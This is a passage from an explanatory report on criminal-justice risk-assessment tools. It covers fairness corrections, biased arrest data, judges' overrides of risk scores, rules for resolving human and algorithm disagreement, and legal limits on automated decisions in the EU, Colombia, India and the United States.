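A court could make the false positive rates match by bringing Southside's down to 15 per cent. It could do this by relabelling 425 of the 600 high-risk people there, chosen at random, as low risk. But then 28 per cent of Southside's low-risk group would be rearrested, compared with 15 per cent of Northside's, and a judge could no longer read the label the same way for both.

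The analysis so far assumes that the recorded base rates reflect actual reoffending. Suppose instead that 40 per cent of people in both places reoffend, but police catch half of the reoffenders in Northside and three-quarters in Southside. That would produce the 20 and 30 per cent in the table. People labelled high-risk would then have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending in Northside but only 53 per cent in Southside. The tool would be badly calibrated to crime because it is calibrated to arrests, which capture a different share of reoffending in each place. Before a court argues about which measure to equalise, it should find out how much of the gap in base rates comes from policing.

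### Whether fairness costs safety

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that many researchers overstate how much accuracy a risk tool loses when it is made fairer, and so how many more people courts would release who go on to commit crimes. Accuracy is usually measured by how well a tool predicts arrests. If arrests are biased, a fairness correction that makes a tool worse at predicting them may make it no worse at predicting crime.

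They trained an ordinary model on COMPAS data and then adjusted it until it classified Black people and everyone else as high risk at about the same rate. Its measured accuracy fell by 31 per cent for Black people and by 5 per cent for others. The next table shows how many mistakes it made, judged by whether each person was recorded as reoffending within two years.

| Mistake | Ordinary model | Adjusted model |
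|---|---|---|
| Black people wrongly rated high risk | 63 | 2 |
| Others wrongly rated high risk | 27 | 1 |
| Black people wrongly rated low risk | 107 | 250 |
| Others wrongly rated low risk | 124 | 171 |

The adjusted model wrongly rated 87 fewer people as high risk but missed 190 more people with a recorded new offence. If the records are right, the adjusted model is better only for someone who thinks missing a reoffender is less than about half as bad as wrongly rating a person as high risk.

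But the records may be wrong. Suppose 52 of those 190 people had done nothing that should worry a court. The ordinary model would then have been wrong to rate them high risk, and the two models would make about the same number of real mistakes. That many errors is conceivable, since Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures in which Black people make up 29 per cent of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users. COMPAS also counts any new misdemeanour or felony, while the judge may mainly want to know about violence. Someone caught with cannabis counts as a missed reoffender in the table, even if releasing him endangered nobody.

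The argument is weaker where police catch one group more often for crimes that both groups commit. In the Northside and Southside example, the extra arrests in Southside are of people who did reoffend. The mistakes are in the Northside data, where half of the reoffenders appear not to have reoffended. Lowering Southside's scores would treat the two places equally, but it would also mean releasing more people who reoffend. A court might still choose to do it, since it already accepts that risk for Northside.

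Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that a correction could be too large. They say it would not reduce public safety if it were no larger than the bias in arrests, but nobody knows how large that bias is. They estimate that Black people's risk scores are 12 to 19 per cent higher than those of otherwise similar people. They cite an 11 per cent racial gap in pretrial detention as evidence that this difference comes from arrests. But judges decide whom to detain, so that gap is weak evidence about whom police arrest. Even a correction of the right size could lower the scores of dangerous men and leave those of men with flimsy arrest records unchanged.

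The experiment has another problem. The adjusted model wrongly rated only three people high risk, which suggests that it rated hardly anyone high risk. Much of the apparent downside of fairness may therefore come from leniency. A better test would keep the number of high-risk ratings the same and change only who gets them.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's strongest argument is that several models can usually predict equally well while treating groups differently, so an agency may be able to find a fairer one without losing accuracy. Finding out requires a search, and they cite researchers who want developers to be responsible for it.

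### Changing what a tool predicts and what it counts

An agency can reduce the influence of policing by choosing a different outcome for its risk tool to predict. Records of missed court dates and violent crime depend less on patrols than records of drug offences do. But violent rearrests are rare, so developers have fewer cases to learn from, and most of the people a tool flags will not be rearrested for violence. Predicting convictions instead of arrests would leave out the arrests that prosecutors drop, but would bring in any bias in charging, along with guilty pleas that people enter because they are detained. The PSA already scores violent arrests separately, although neither the Dane County trial nor the Utah trial tested whether using only that score would make a court fairer.

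Agencies can also drop inputs, which sometimes makes a tool better at predicting crime. Suppose two men each have two past arrests, and one of them lives in a heavily policed area. He has probably committed fewer crimes than the other man, because police in his area catch more of the crime that occurs. For the same reason, he is more likely to be arrested again. A tool that uses his address will therefore raise his score when it should lower it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai take this example from Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), who conclude that such a tool should leave the neighbourhood out.

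Even without the address, the arrest record still reflects police decisions. A formula could discount the parts that depend most on those decisions, for example by counting a drug possession conviction as half a burglary conviction. Some prosecutors in North Carolina already discount records in roughly this way, but there is no comparable test of a formula that does it. The discount would sometimes be wrong, because a few possession convictions do signal trouble. Somebody also has to choose the size of the discount, and the one half in this example is only a guess.

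### Thresholds, and why a late correction depends on earlier stages

Another remedy is to keep the scores and change the cut-off. In the example where police catch different shares of reoffenders, a 40 per cent chance of rearrest in Southside and a 27 per cent chance in Northside both mean a 53 per cent chance of reoffending. A court that wanted to treat equal risks equally would therefore need two cut-offs. This corrects for unequal policing without rebuilding the tool, but it requires knowing how many crimes police miss. It also means that two people with the same score can be treated differently, which many people would consider unfair. Cut-offs that depend on race also raise legal problems.

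In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) show how to choose the cut-offs when an earlier stage is also biased. They returned to Michigan's child protection service and simulated an algorithm that took over the investigators' decision about foster care. The algorithm estimated each child's chance of facing another investigation within six months if left at home, and recommended foster care if that chance was above a cut-off.

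The algorithm placed as many children of each race as investigators did when its cut-offs were 29.9 per cent for white children and 24.2 per cent for Black children. Among children who would have faced another investigation, it placed Black children more often than white children by about 4 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points for the human investigators. Lowering the white cut-off to 28.6 per cent closed the algorithm's gap.

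But it closed the gap only among families that screeners had already chosen to investigate. Screeners passed on about 63.3 per cent of the calls about Black children at this level of risk, and 59.5 per cent of the calls about white children. If investigators then place 7 per cent of both groups, the outcome for all callers is still unequal:

- Black children: 63.3% × 7% = 4.4%
- White children: 59.5% × 7% = 4.2%

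To offset the screeners' bias, investigators would have to place about 7.5 per cent of the white children, because 59.5% × 7.5% is also about 4.4%. This would require a cut-off of 28.0 per cent for white children. A correction that seemed complete at the investigators' stage was therefore too small for the whole system.

Baron and colleagues suggest using the same method for prosecutors' decisions that follow biased arrests. If an agency can measure the earlier bias, the method would let it calculate how much more correction it needs.

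The simulation equalises treatment by placing more white children in foster care, including some who would have been safe at home. The researchers don't claim to know whether families would be better off overall. A court that copied the method could equalise detention by jailing more people from the group it had treated leniently, or it could raise the other group's cut-off and jail fewer people. The calculation gives no reason to prefer either option, so a legislature should say which it wants.

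A correction like this also goes out of date. In the two-group example from the previous section, prosecutors could offset biased arrests by charging 54.5 per cent of the people arrested in the second group instead of 60 per cent. If police then started arresting both groups equally, the same rule would lead to 109 charges in the second group and 120 in the first. Whoever sets a correction at a later stage has to measure the earlier stages again whenever police change how they work.

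### Making later officials look again

The remaining changes to the decision itself concern people more than software. One is to hide an earlier score until the next official has made a first judgement. Mercer's judge would read the file and write "release" or "detain" before opening the score. If she then changed her mind, she would record why. This would prevent her from starting with the tool's number and adjusting it slightly, and the court would learn how often the score changes decisions and for which defendants.

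The judge's first judgement would still rest on the charge and the police report, so any bias in those would remain. The extra step might take only a minute, but that is a quarter of a four-minute hearing. Race-blind charging follows the same order, and its pilot found no clear effect on charging. The PSA trials compared judges who had the score with judges who didn't, so they give no evidence on when to show it.

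Checking the original evidence is slower but can correct more errors. A prosecutor who watches the video may find that the man in the report never ran. A clerk who phones the hospital can find out why Mercer missed court, which would change the recommendation in his case. An audit of the tool would not reveal either error, because the tool correctly processed the facts it was given.

At ten minutes a file, checking everything would take an office with 10,000 cases a year almost 1,700 hours, or most of one full-time job. The office could save much of that time by checking only the facts that would change the decision. Software can find these by removing one fact at a time and recalculating the score. If Mercer's recommendation changes when the missed court date is removed, someone should check that date.

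Requiring review of body-camera footage has better evidence behind it than the other remedies, because one study found that racial gaps in imprisonment shrank in North Carolina after prosecutors and judges could see the footage. However, the study measured the effect of introducing cameras, not of requiring anyone to watch the footage. Footage also can't show the people whom officers saw doing the same thing as the defendant but decided not to stop.

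### Following cases from arrest to outcome

An audit of the whole process would link each person's police, prosecution, court and prison records, then compare what happened to similar people from the first stage to the last. It would show an agency where to act and whether a remedy has only moved the bias to another stage, though it wouldn't remove any bias. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of separate components can't reliably show whether a system is fair, since biased components can sometimes cancel out.

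Single-stage audits are still useful if they address a narrow question. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) examined charging decisions after about 20,000 felony arrests in one American county to estimate whether a prosecutor would have charged the same person if the file had suggested a different race. Researchers can estimate this from arrest records even if the arrests were biased, because the arrest comes before the prosecutor opens the file. But they need to know everything relevant that the prosecutor knew. If she saw witness statements that they didn't, and those were more common in white people's cases, the estimate would be wrong.

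Checking charging decisions for bias covers only the prosecutor. A county could find no bias in charging and still charge far too many people from Southside, because police arrested people there for things they ignored in Northside. Arrest records can't show this because they omit everyone police let go. A full audit therefore has to start before the arrest, with records of stops, emergency calls and warnings. Many of these records don't exist, and officers would have to spend time creating them.

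Linked records can also correct errors in how officials record race. Baron and colleagues matched child protection files to school records in which families had stated their own race. Investigators had recorded a different race for 9 per cent of the white children and 11 per cent of the Black children, often "multiracial" or "other". Studies that use only the investigators' labels usually leave those children out. The researchers estimated that this hid about 24 per cent of the racial gap in foster care placements, although their estimate of the total gap was imprecise. Police also often record race by sight, so an audit of arrests could miss part of a racial gap in the same way.

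The auditor also has to choose the groups and the outcome carefully. Dwork and Ilvento warn that a system can look fair by race and by sex while treating parents of one race and sex badly. If the outcome is "detained by a judge", the audit will miss people who stayed in jail because they couldn't pay a small bail. Counting nights in jail, whatever the reason, would include them.

The agencies that handle a criminal case often keep separate databases, and linking them puts a lot of sensitive information in one place. A county could start by linking arrests and charges, which requires only one shared case number. It should also save the file and any score as they stood at each decision, because a record that officials later correct won't show what the judge saw.

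## What to do when the AI and the human disagree

Suppose a risk tool recommends releasing Mercer and the judge wants to jail him. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) points out that these tools' recommendations are only advisory, so she can usually jail him anyway, but whether she should depends on why she disagrees.

### Four causes of disagreement

She may know a fact the tool doesn't use, such as a threat Mercer made to a witness. If someone can confirm the fact and it bears on the risk, she should normally prevail. The tool may also use a fact she missed, such as a pending charge in another county, so the first step is to compare the facts each used.

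Sometimes the human and the AI use the same facts but make different predictions. The judge thinks one missed court date nearly proves that Mercer will miss another, but most past defendants who missed one date returned to court. Records of what happened with similar defendants might settle this disagreement, though arguing won't.

A judge may agree that a defendant's risk is 14 per cent but think that 14 per cent is too high. That is a disagreement about aims, which data can't resolve. If many judges reject the cut-off, officials should review it before they blame the judges.

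Finally, one side may have made a mistake. The missed court date could belong to another Carl Mercer, or the judge could have misread the charge. Someone should correct the record and recalculate the score, then tell whoever keeps the database, or the same error will reappear at sentencing. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives faulty data and unusual facts as reasons to let a human override a formula.

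A court could identify the source of most disagreements by asking the judge to write down her own estimate of the risk and the fact that matters most to her. If her estimate is close to the tool's, the disagreement is about aims. If her estimate is much higher and the formula already includes that fact, she is weighing it differently. If the formula leaves the fact out, or the record has it wrong, somebody should check it.

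### Whether judges' overrides improve on the tool

The most detailed evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points formula scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest, about 16 per cent of defendants, and some form of release for the rest.

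Judges released 54 per cent of the people whom the tool recommended detaining, and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing. The tool recommended release much more often, so 1,000 cases would include roughly 100 overrides towards detention and 85 towards release. Detention here includes jail for people who couldn't pay their bail.

The law required these judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, which removes most disagreements about aims. Judges could still differ from the tool over how much risk to accept, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at that judge's release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or are rearrested. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, she chose worse than the tool, however strict or lenient she meant to be.

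Some of those 80 would be people she had jailed, so the researchers estimated the missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient judges, who received their cases largely by chance. For everyone below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among the people that judge released. They extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everybody, then repeated this for a range of scores.

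About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10 per cent did better. On average, overrides raised the share of released people who missed court or had a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than random choice would have, but the margin of error is about 28 points either way, so this may not be true of most of them. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests, so the weaker judges weren't simply concentrating on the worst crimes.

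The better judges overrode the formula about as often as the others and used the facts in it in almost the same way, but the two groups differed in how they used facts the formula left out. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted much. They were also more likely to release people with an aggravating factor on file, such as a threat to a victim or witness, which did predict trouble. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones gave more weight to race.

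Weaker judges also reacted to news unrelated to the case. After police arrested another defendant who was on release for a serious violent crime committed during that release, these judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates hardly changed. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants, and it did not detectably reduce missed court dates or new arrests.

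The judges in this city usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had few extra facts to draw on. A judge who hears from the lawyers first might do better. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched about 70 per cent of the tool's recommendations when the judge had not seen them, and the tool alone was never clearly better than the judge.

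### What an override towards detention costs

Suppose a court thinks releasing someone who reoffends is twice as bad as detaining someone who would not. By the earlier formula, detention is then worthwhile only when the risk is above one in three. If judges override the tool to detain 100 people whose true risk is 25 per cent, they detain 25 who would have reoffended and 75 who would not. If each needless detention counts as one unit of harm, the overrides prevent 25 × 2 = 50 units and cause 75.

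Because of the selective labels problem, the court can't see that the risk was 25 per cent. It sees 100 people in jail and no new crimes, which looks like a success. The judges may also have had a good reason to pick these 100. If all 100 had threatened witnesses, their risk might have been 60 per cent. The overrides would then have prevented harm worth 120 and caused harm worth only 40.

Comparing strict and lenient judges can give an estimate, and the averages that Angelova and colleagues published allow a rough calculation for their city. If judges had released everyone the tool recommended releasing, about 13.8 per cent would have missed court or been arrested again. Among those in this group whom judges did release, the rate works out at about 14.4 per cent. For both figures to be right, the people judges detained against the tool's advice must have had a risk of only about 9 per cent.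 The margin of error is wide, but even its upper end, about 23 per cent, is well below one in three.

Decisions to release someone against the tool's advice are easier to check because the outcomes are visible. By the same rough arithmetic, about 29 per cent of the people released this way got into trouble. That is below the cut-off of one in three, so on this weighting the judges were right, on average, to release them. A court that thought a missed offender was three times as bad as a needless detention would have a cut-off of 25 per cent and would conclude that the judges were wrong, on average, to release them.

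Judges know that other people can see only some of their mistakes. In *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) notes that mistakes become visible only after lenient decisions, which may push decision-makers to be too harsh.

### Overrides in Kentucky

A recommendation to release can relieve some of that pressure, because a judge who follows it can share the blame. Kentucky was among the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment before trial, according to The Intercept (2020). In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone the state's tool rated low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for people rated high risk.

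*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) measured the effect using court records from 2011 to 2013. The tool calculated risk the same way throughout this period. Before the law, judges released about 31 per cent of the low- and moderate-risk group without money bail, and the law raised that by 15 percentage points. The rate also rose by about 15 points for people who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. Judges already knew these people were low risk, so better prediction can't easily explain the change. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame if something went wrong.

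More than half of the people with a lenient recommendation still had to pay for their release. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, following every recommendation would have raised the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. It rose by only 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent. The increase may have been smaller than the change in bail orders because many people were already paying for their release.

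In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black and white defendants in the low- and moderate-risk group had received lenient bail at similar rates before the law, but afterwards there was a gap of about 10 points. If judges had followed the tool's ratings exactly, Black defendants as a whole would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

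*Ghosting the Machine* cites earlier Kentucky research as showing that judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. That is true of the state as a whole, but most of the difference arose between judges rather than from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright let the law's effect vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

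Suppose a judge in a mostly white county follows 60 per cent of lenient recommendations, and a judge in a county with many Black residents follows 30 per cent. Each treats everyone in her own court alike, yet Black defendants across the state benefit less from the recommendations. Something similar happened in Kentucky, where judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation by about 4 percentage points less. Publishing override rates for every county would reveal this disparity, whereas checking each judge for bias would miss most of it.

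### Signs of over-reliance and signs of disregard

People can follow a tool too much or too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when the evidence clearly shows that the algorithm is more accurate. Some people knowingly give up accuracy for some control over the output. Both habits make decisions worse, and the override rate alone can't reveal either.

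| What a court can check | Sign of over-reliance | Sign of disregard |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a known error in the data | She follows the tool anyway | She overrides it no more often than in other cases |
| Cases just either side of the cut-off | Her decisions change sharply although the risk hardly does | Her decisions don't change, and she never mentions the score |
| Outcomes of her overrides | She makes very few, even when she has strong contrary facts | They turn out no better than random choices |
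| Her written reasons | They repeat the score | They repeat a stock phrase or a fact the score already counts |

Judges in the same court can both override recommendations and be swayed by them. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges rejected most recommendations to detain, and for most judges, overriding made their decisions less accurate. Yet release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation switched from release to detain. People just above and just below that threshold pose similar risks, so the recommendation itself probably swayed some judges.

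A judge may also follow a tool to protect herself. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and rates of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. An agency that measured success by how often judges followed the tool would have counted this change as an improvement.

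### Whether the human should decide first

Disagreements are also easier to interpret if the judge records a first decision before she sees the score, as suggested in the previous section. If she sees a recommendation to release first and then orders release, nobody can tell whether she agreed with it or just deferred to it.

Suppose a judge's first view differs from the tool's in 30 of 100 cases, and she changes her mind to agree with it in 10 of them. The court can check those 10 files for errors in the data. If she switches just as often when the tool has used a wrong conviction as when its facts are right, she is relying on it too much. If she never switches, even when the score draws her attention to something she overlooked, the court is paying for a tool that doesn't affect her decisions.

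A drawback of deciding first is that people tend to defend a view they have already written down. This may be one reason volunteers in an experiment mentioned earlier rarely changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. A judge who has already decided to jail Mercer may look for reasons to discount a low score.

The mid-Atlantic study doesn't show whether judges should make a first decision before or after seeing the tool's output, because they received the facts, the scores and the recommendation in a single report. Until someone tests this, a sensible compromise is to ask judges for a decision before they see the output in a random tenth of cases. This would take little time and would still show how the tool changes each judge's decisions. Requiring a first decision in every case makes more sense when the human has facts the tool lacks, as at a parole hearing, than when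 she only reads the same file.

### Rules for settling a disagreement

A court needs a rule for what happens next, and each rule puts the cost of its mistakes on different people.

| Rule | Who bears its errors | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| The human always prevails | Defendants who get a weak judge, and victims of people she wrongly releases | A judge cites the tool when it agrees with her and ignores it otherwise |
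| The AI's proposal stands unless the judge gives written reasons | People whose unusual facts nobody had time to write down | Judges paste in a stock reason |
| The AI may only make a decision more lenient | Victims of people released by mistake | Judges start with a harsher decision because they expect the AI to soften it |
| A second human reviews the case | People who wait in jail for the review | The reviewer signs whatever a colleague wants |
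| The disagreement triggers a hearing or more evidence | People who wait, and others whose cases get less time | A judge agrees with the AI to avoid the extra work |
| The AI decides where its record is better | People with relevant facts that the AI can't use | Whoever chooses the outcome to measure can favour one side |

The simplest rule is to let the human always prevail, which allows her to act on a new fact or correct an obvious error. But in the mid-Atlantic results, most of the judges made worse choices when they used that freedom.

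Kentucky had a weak form of the second rule. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a court officer a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk". Even this small requirement came with a large rise in lenient bail, although the law also protected judges from blame, which may explain more of the rise. A stricter form would make the judge name a specific fact, and software would show her whether the score already counts it. If she typed "missed a court date", she would see that Mercer had already received points for it.

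Making overrides harder doesn't balance them between release and detention, though. In the mid-Atlantic city, the officers who prepared the reports needed a supervisor's approval to suggest an override. They suggested one in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

Kentucky's law also provides the best evidence on using AI only to make decisions more lenient. Lenient bail for high-risk defendants stayed about the same after the law took effect, so judges don't seem to have treated the lack of a lenient recommendation as a warning, which is one worry about this rule. But judges could refuse the leniency, and they did so unevenly. If a low score led to release automatically, people with the same score would get the same benefit in every county. Some of those released would commit crimes that a judge might have prevented, so a legislature would have to decide that the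 trade is worth making.

If nine judges in ten do worse than the tool, a second judge picked at random to review the case probably will too, especially if she reads the same file. A second person is more useful for finding errors in the record than for deciding the case again. She should see the judge's and the tool's proposals without knowing which is which, and have time to check facts outside the file, for example by phoning a hospital.

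Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research by its doctoral student Zhiqiang Zhang and his co-authors on admission to programmes that offer treatment instead of prison. The researchers would trust the algorithm where it is confident, and have officers review the uncertain cases or collect more data on them. They caution that officers can review only some cases in depth, and that more data and oversight don't always improve decisions. Reviewing cases where the human and the algorithm disagree would catch some that their approach misses, where the algorithm is confident but the human has noticed something wrong.

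The extra work looks manageable. The mid-Atlantic study covers about 11,000 cases a year, and judges overrode the tool in 18 per cent of them. Holding a hearing for each override would mean about 2,000 hearings a year, or five or six a day. Limiting hearings to overrides towards detention would mean about three a day.

Letting the AI overrule judges with poor records has some logic, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped to predict her results in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, and experience, party and a law degree didn't help. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but that is a crude reason to take away an individual judge's discretion. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about the people they released who then got into trouble,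 which carries less risk than removing a judge's power because of a noisy estimate. The law may also require a human to decide, as the next section explains.

At release hearings, the procedure should depend on the direction of the override. A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice need only give a written reason, because the court can count the mistakes afterwards. Mistaken detentions stay hidden, so an override towards detention has to be checked before it is made final. A judge who wants to jail someone against the tool's advice should hold a hearing within a day, with a defence lawyer present, and name a confirmed fact that the score doesn't already count. If the judge can't, the defendant should be released. Kentucky's experience supports a default in favour of release, but no one has trialled the hearing requirement.

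This rule wouldn't suit sentencing, where judges often disagree with a tool because they have other legitimate aims, as they seem to have done in Virginia. In sentencing, the judge's decision should stand, and she should explain what she gave weight to besides risk.

### Whether human oversight makes a bad tool safe

All of these rules assume that the tool is good enough to use. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that policies often rely on a promise of human oversight instead of proof that the tool is good enough. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by automated means, a restriction that may require little more than a person somewhere in the process.

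Green finds two flaws in these policies. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking the policies expect, and as a result the policies legitimise faulty tools without fixing them. Suppose a county buys a tool that makes many mistakes about young defendants. When critics object, officials can reply that a judge makes every final decision. When the tool contributes to a wrongful detention, the vendor and the county can blame the judge who signed the order.

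He would replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. First, the county would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, with evidence that the tool improves human decisions and that any human checks work. If the tool is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the county shouldn't use it, even with a judge in charge. Second, the county would publish its justification and evidence, and it couldn't use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved it.

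One objection is that judges do not simply follow AI advice. In the mid-Atlantic city, they rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. Judges in the Utah trial by Imai and colleagues often set bail against the tool's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that overrides are common and that AI advice has had at most modest effects on decisions before trial and at sentencing.

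These figures are good evidence that judges don't simply do whatever a computer recommends. But they don't answer Green's main point, because an override protects a defendant only if it corrects a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found limited evidence on when overrides improve decisions, and the mid-Atlantic study suggests that only a few judges' overrides do. If a county defends a bad tool by citing its judges' high override rate, it is relying on corrections that may be no better than chance.

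A weakness of Green's proposal is that it requires evidence before a court may use a tool, while a judge who works without one never has to show that she predicts well. In the mid-Atlantic city, a simple points formula would have led to better decisions than most of the judges made. A public review should therefore compare the tool with the decisions judges already make. Otherwise, it could reject an imperfect formula and leave defendants with worse decisions.

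## What the law requires humans to decide

Few laws explicitly require a human to make a particular decision in a criminal case, and most require something weaker. A law can ban a use of AI, require a human to decide, require a human to check the AI's output, require officials to disclose that they used it, or let the defendant challenge it. A ban could keep Mercer's face off the detective's list, while under a disclosure rule he would only learn that it was there.

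### Europe's ban on predicting crime from a profile

*Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data. Police could not, for example, feed the age, address and debts of everyone on Mercer's street into a program and watch whoever scored highest. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Ireland and Denmark have exemptions from the part of the ban that covers using such systems.

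The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the word "solely" leaves a lot of crime prediction legal. The ban also exempts AI that helps a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses similar reasoning to allow reoffending scores. A prison may use AI to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending because his conviction is a verifiable fact. The Commission applies the same argument to young suspects whom police have just detained. The argument is weaker there, because police can arrest the wrong person, as they did with Robert Dillon.

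It is less clear whether the ban would cover a list like Chicago's, which scored people based on arrest records rather than on suspicion of a particular crime. In one of the Commission's examples, the ban does not cover software that looks for suspects when a child goes missing, because the software uses past crimes and other verifiable facts. Police might make the same argument for a list based on arrests, though an arrest is much weaker evidence of a past crime than a conviction.

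The ban doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, as long as they don't single out individuals. The Act therefore does little about the feedback loop between patrols and police records.

### High-risk tools

The Act allows high-risk systems under conditions that include testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Commission's examples for police, and its examples for courts in *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, show which systems it considers high-risk.

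| Part of the case | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Assessing whether a witness is credible | Predicting where burglaries will happen; reading number plates |
| Sentencing and parole | Estimating the chance of reoffending | Sorting past convictions into a file for an officer |
| Judgment | Drafting a ruling; suggesting how the law applies to the facts | Transcribing a hearing; searching case law by keyword |

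The Commission accepts that a faulty transcript may affect someone's fundamental rights, but exempts transcription software because it isn't meant to analyse the case. Its examples also exempt software that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and flags facts she hasn't addressed, provided it doesn't suggest how to decide them. This use resembles the one that looked promising for verdicts.

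A simple points formula may not count as AI under the EU's definition. In that case, the strictest rules would not cover the kind of tool that most of the evidence comes from.

### What a human check involves

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override that output or stop the system. Because these requirements concern what overseers are able to do, a system would not be in breach merely because a judge who could override its scores never does.

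Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face from surveillance footage. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the right training and authority have separately confirmed it. But the rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A legislature could therefore remove the second check from police searches, which are the most likely to end in an arrest.

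Two people who compare the same blurred photograph with the same face also tend to make the same mistake. Article 26 of the Act also bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded footage. Here too, the word "solely" matters, because police in Dillon's case could have replied that the restaurant's manager had picked him out as well. Detroit's rule, which requires evidence unrelated to the suspect's face, would have protected him better.

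None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them for law enforcement and other listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, AI components of certain large EU databases have until December 31, 2030 to comply if they were in service before August 2, 2027.

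The amendment also changed two rules that affect oversight. Organisations that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it, but they must still take measures to support that understanding. Agencies that use high-risk systems now have a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A court could use this to check whether its score treats two ethnic groups differently.

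### Rules that reserve the decision for a human

An older European law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, comes closer to requiring a human decision. It covers personal data in criminal cases, including data that courts handle. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they harm someone's legal position or significantly affect them. The rule applies to any automated method, including a points formula that doesn't use AI.

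The prohibition has a large exception. A country may authorise automated decisions by law if it provides safeguards, which must include a right to have a human intervene. A European country could therefore have a law like Louisiana's, which bars some prisoners from a parole hearing because of a score, but it would have to let them ask a person to reconsider. A person would then be involved only if the prisoner knew about this right and used it.

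A recital in the AI Act's introduction states that final decision-making in court "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret the law but create no duties of their own.

Colombia's Constitutional Court held in judgment T-323 of 2024 that judges may use AI for support but may not let it replace their own reasoning about facts, law and outcome. They must also disclose how they used it and verify its output. The case concerned a judge in Cartagena who had asked ChatGPT questions and included its answers in a ruling about healthcare costs for an autistic child. The Court let the ruling stand because the judge had reached his own decision before using ChatGPT. It went further than the province's highest court in the Argentine robbery case, which was willing to review only the published reasons.

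The High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a stricter policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. Judges there may not use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, and courts must record each use of AI and the human check that followed. The EU would allow software that drafts judgments but treat it as high-risk. Kerala's rule is simpler but may be harder to enforce, because a judge who privately asks a chatbot what to do leaves no trace in the court's records.

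### What *State v. Loomis* allowed

The United States has no comparable national law. CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026) reports that 38 states adopted AI legislation last year, though much of it concerns subjects other than criminal justice. The best-known authority on risk scores at sentencing is still *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that binds only that state's courts.

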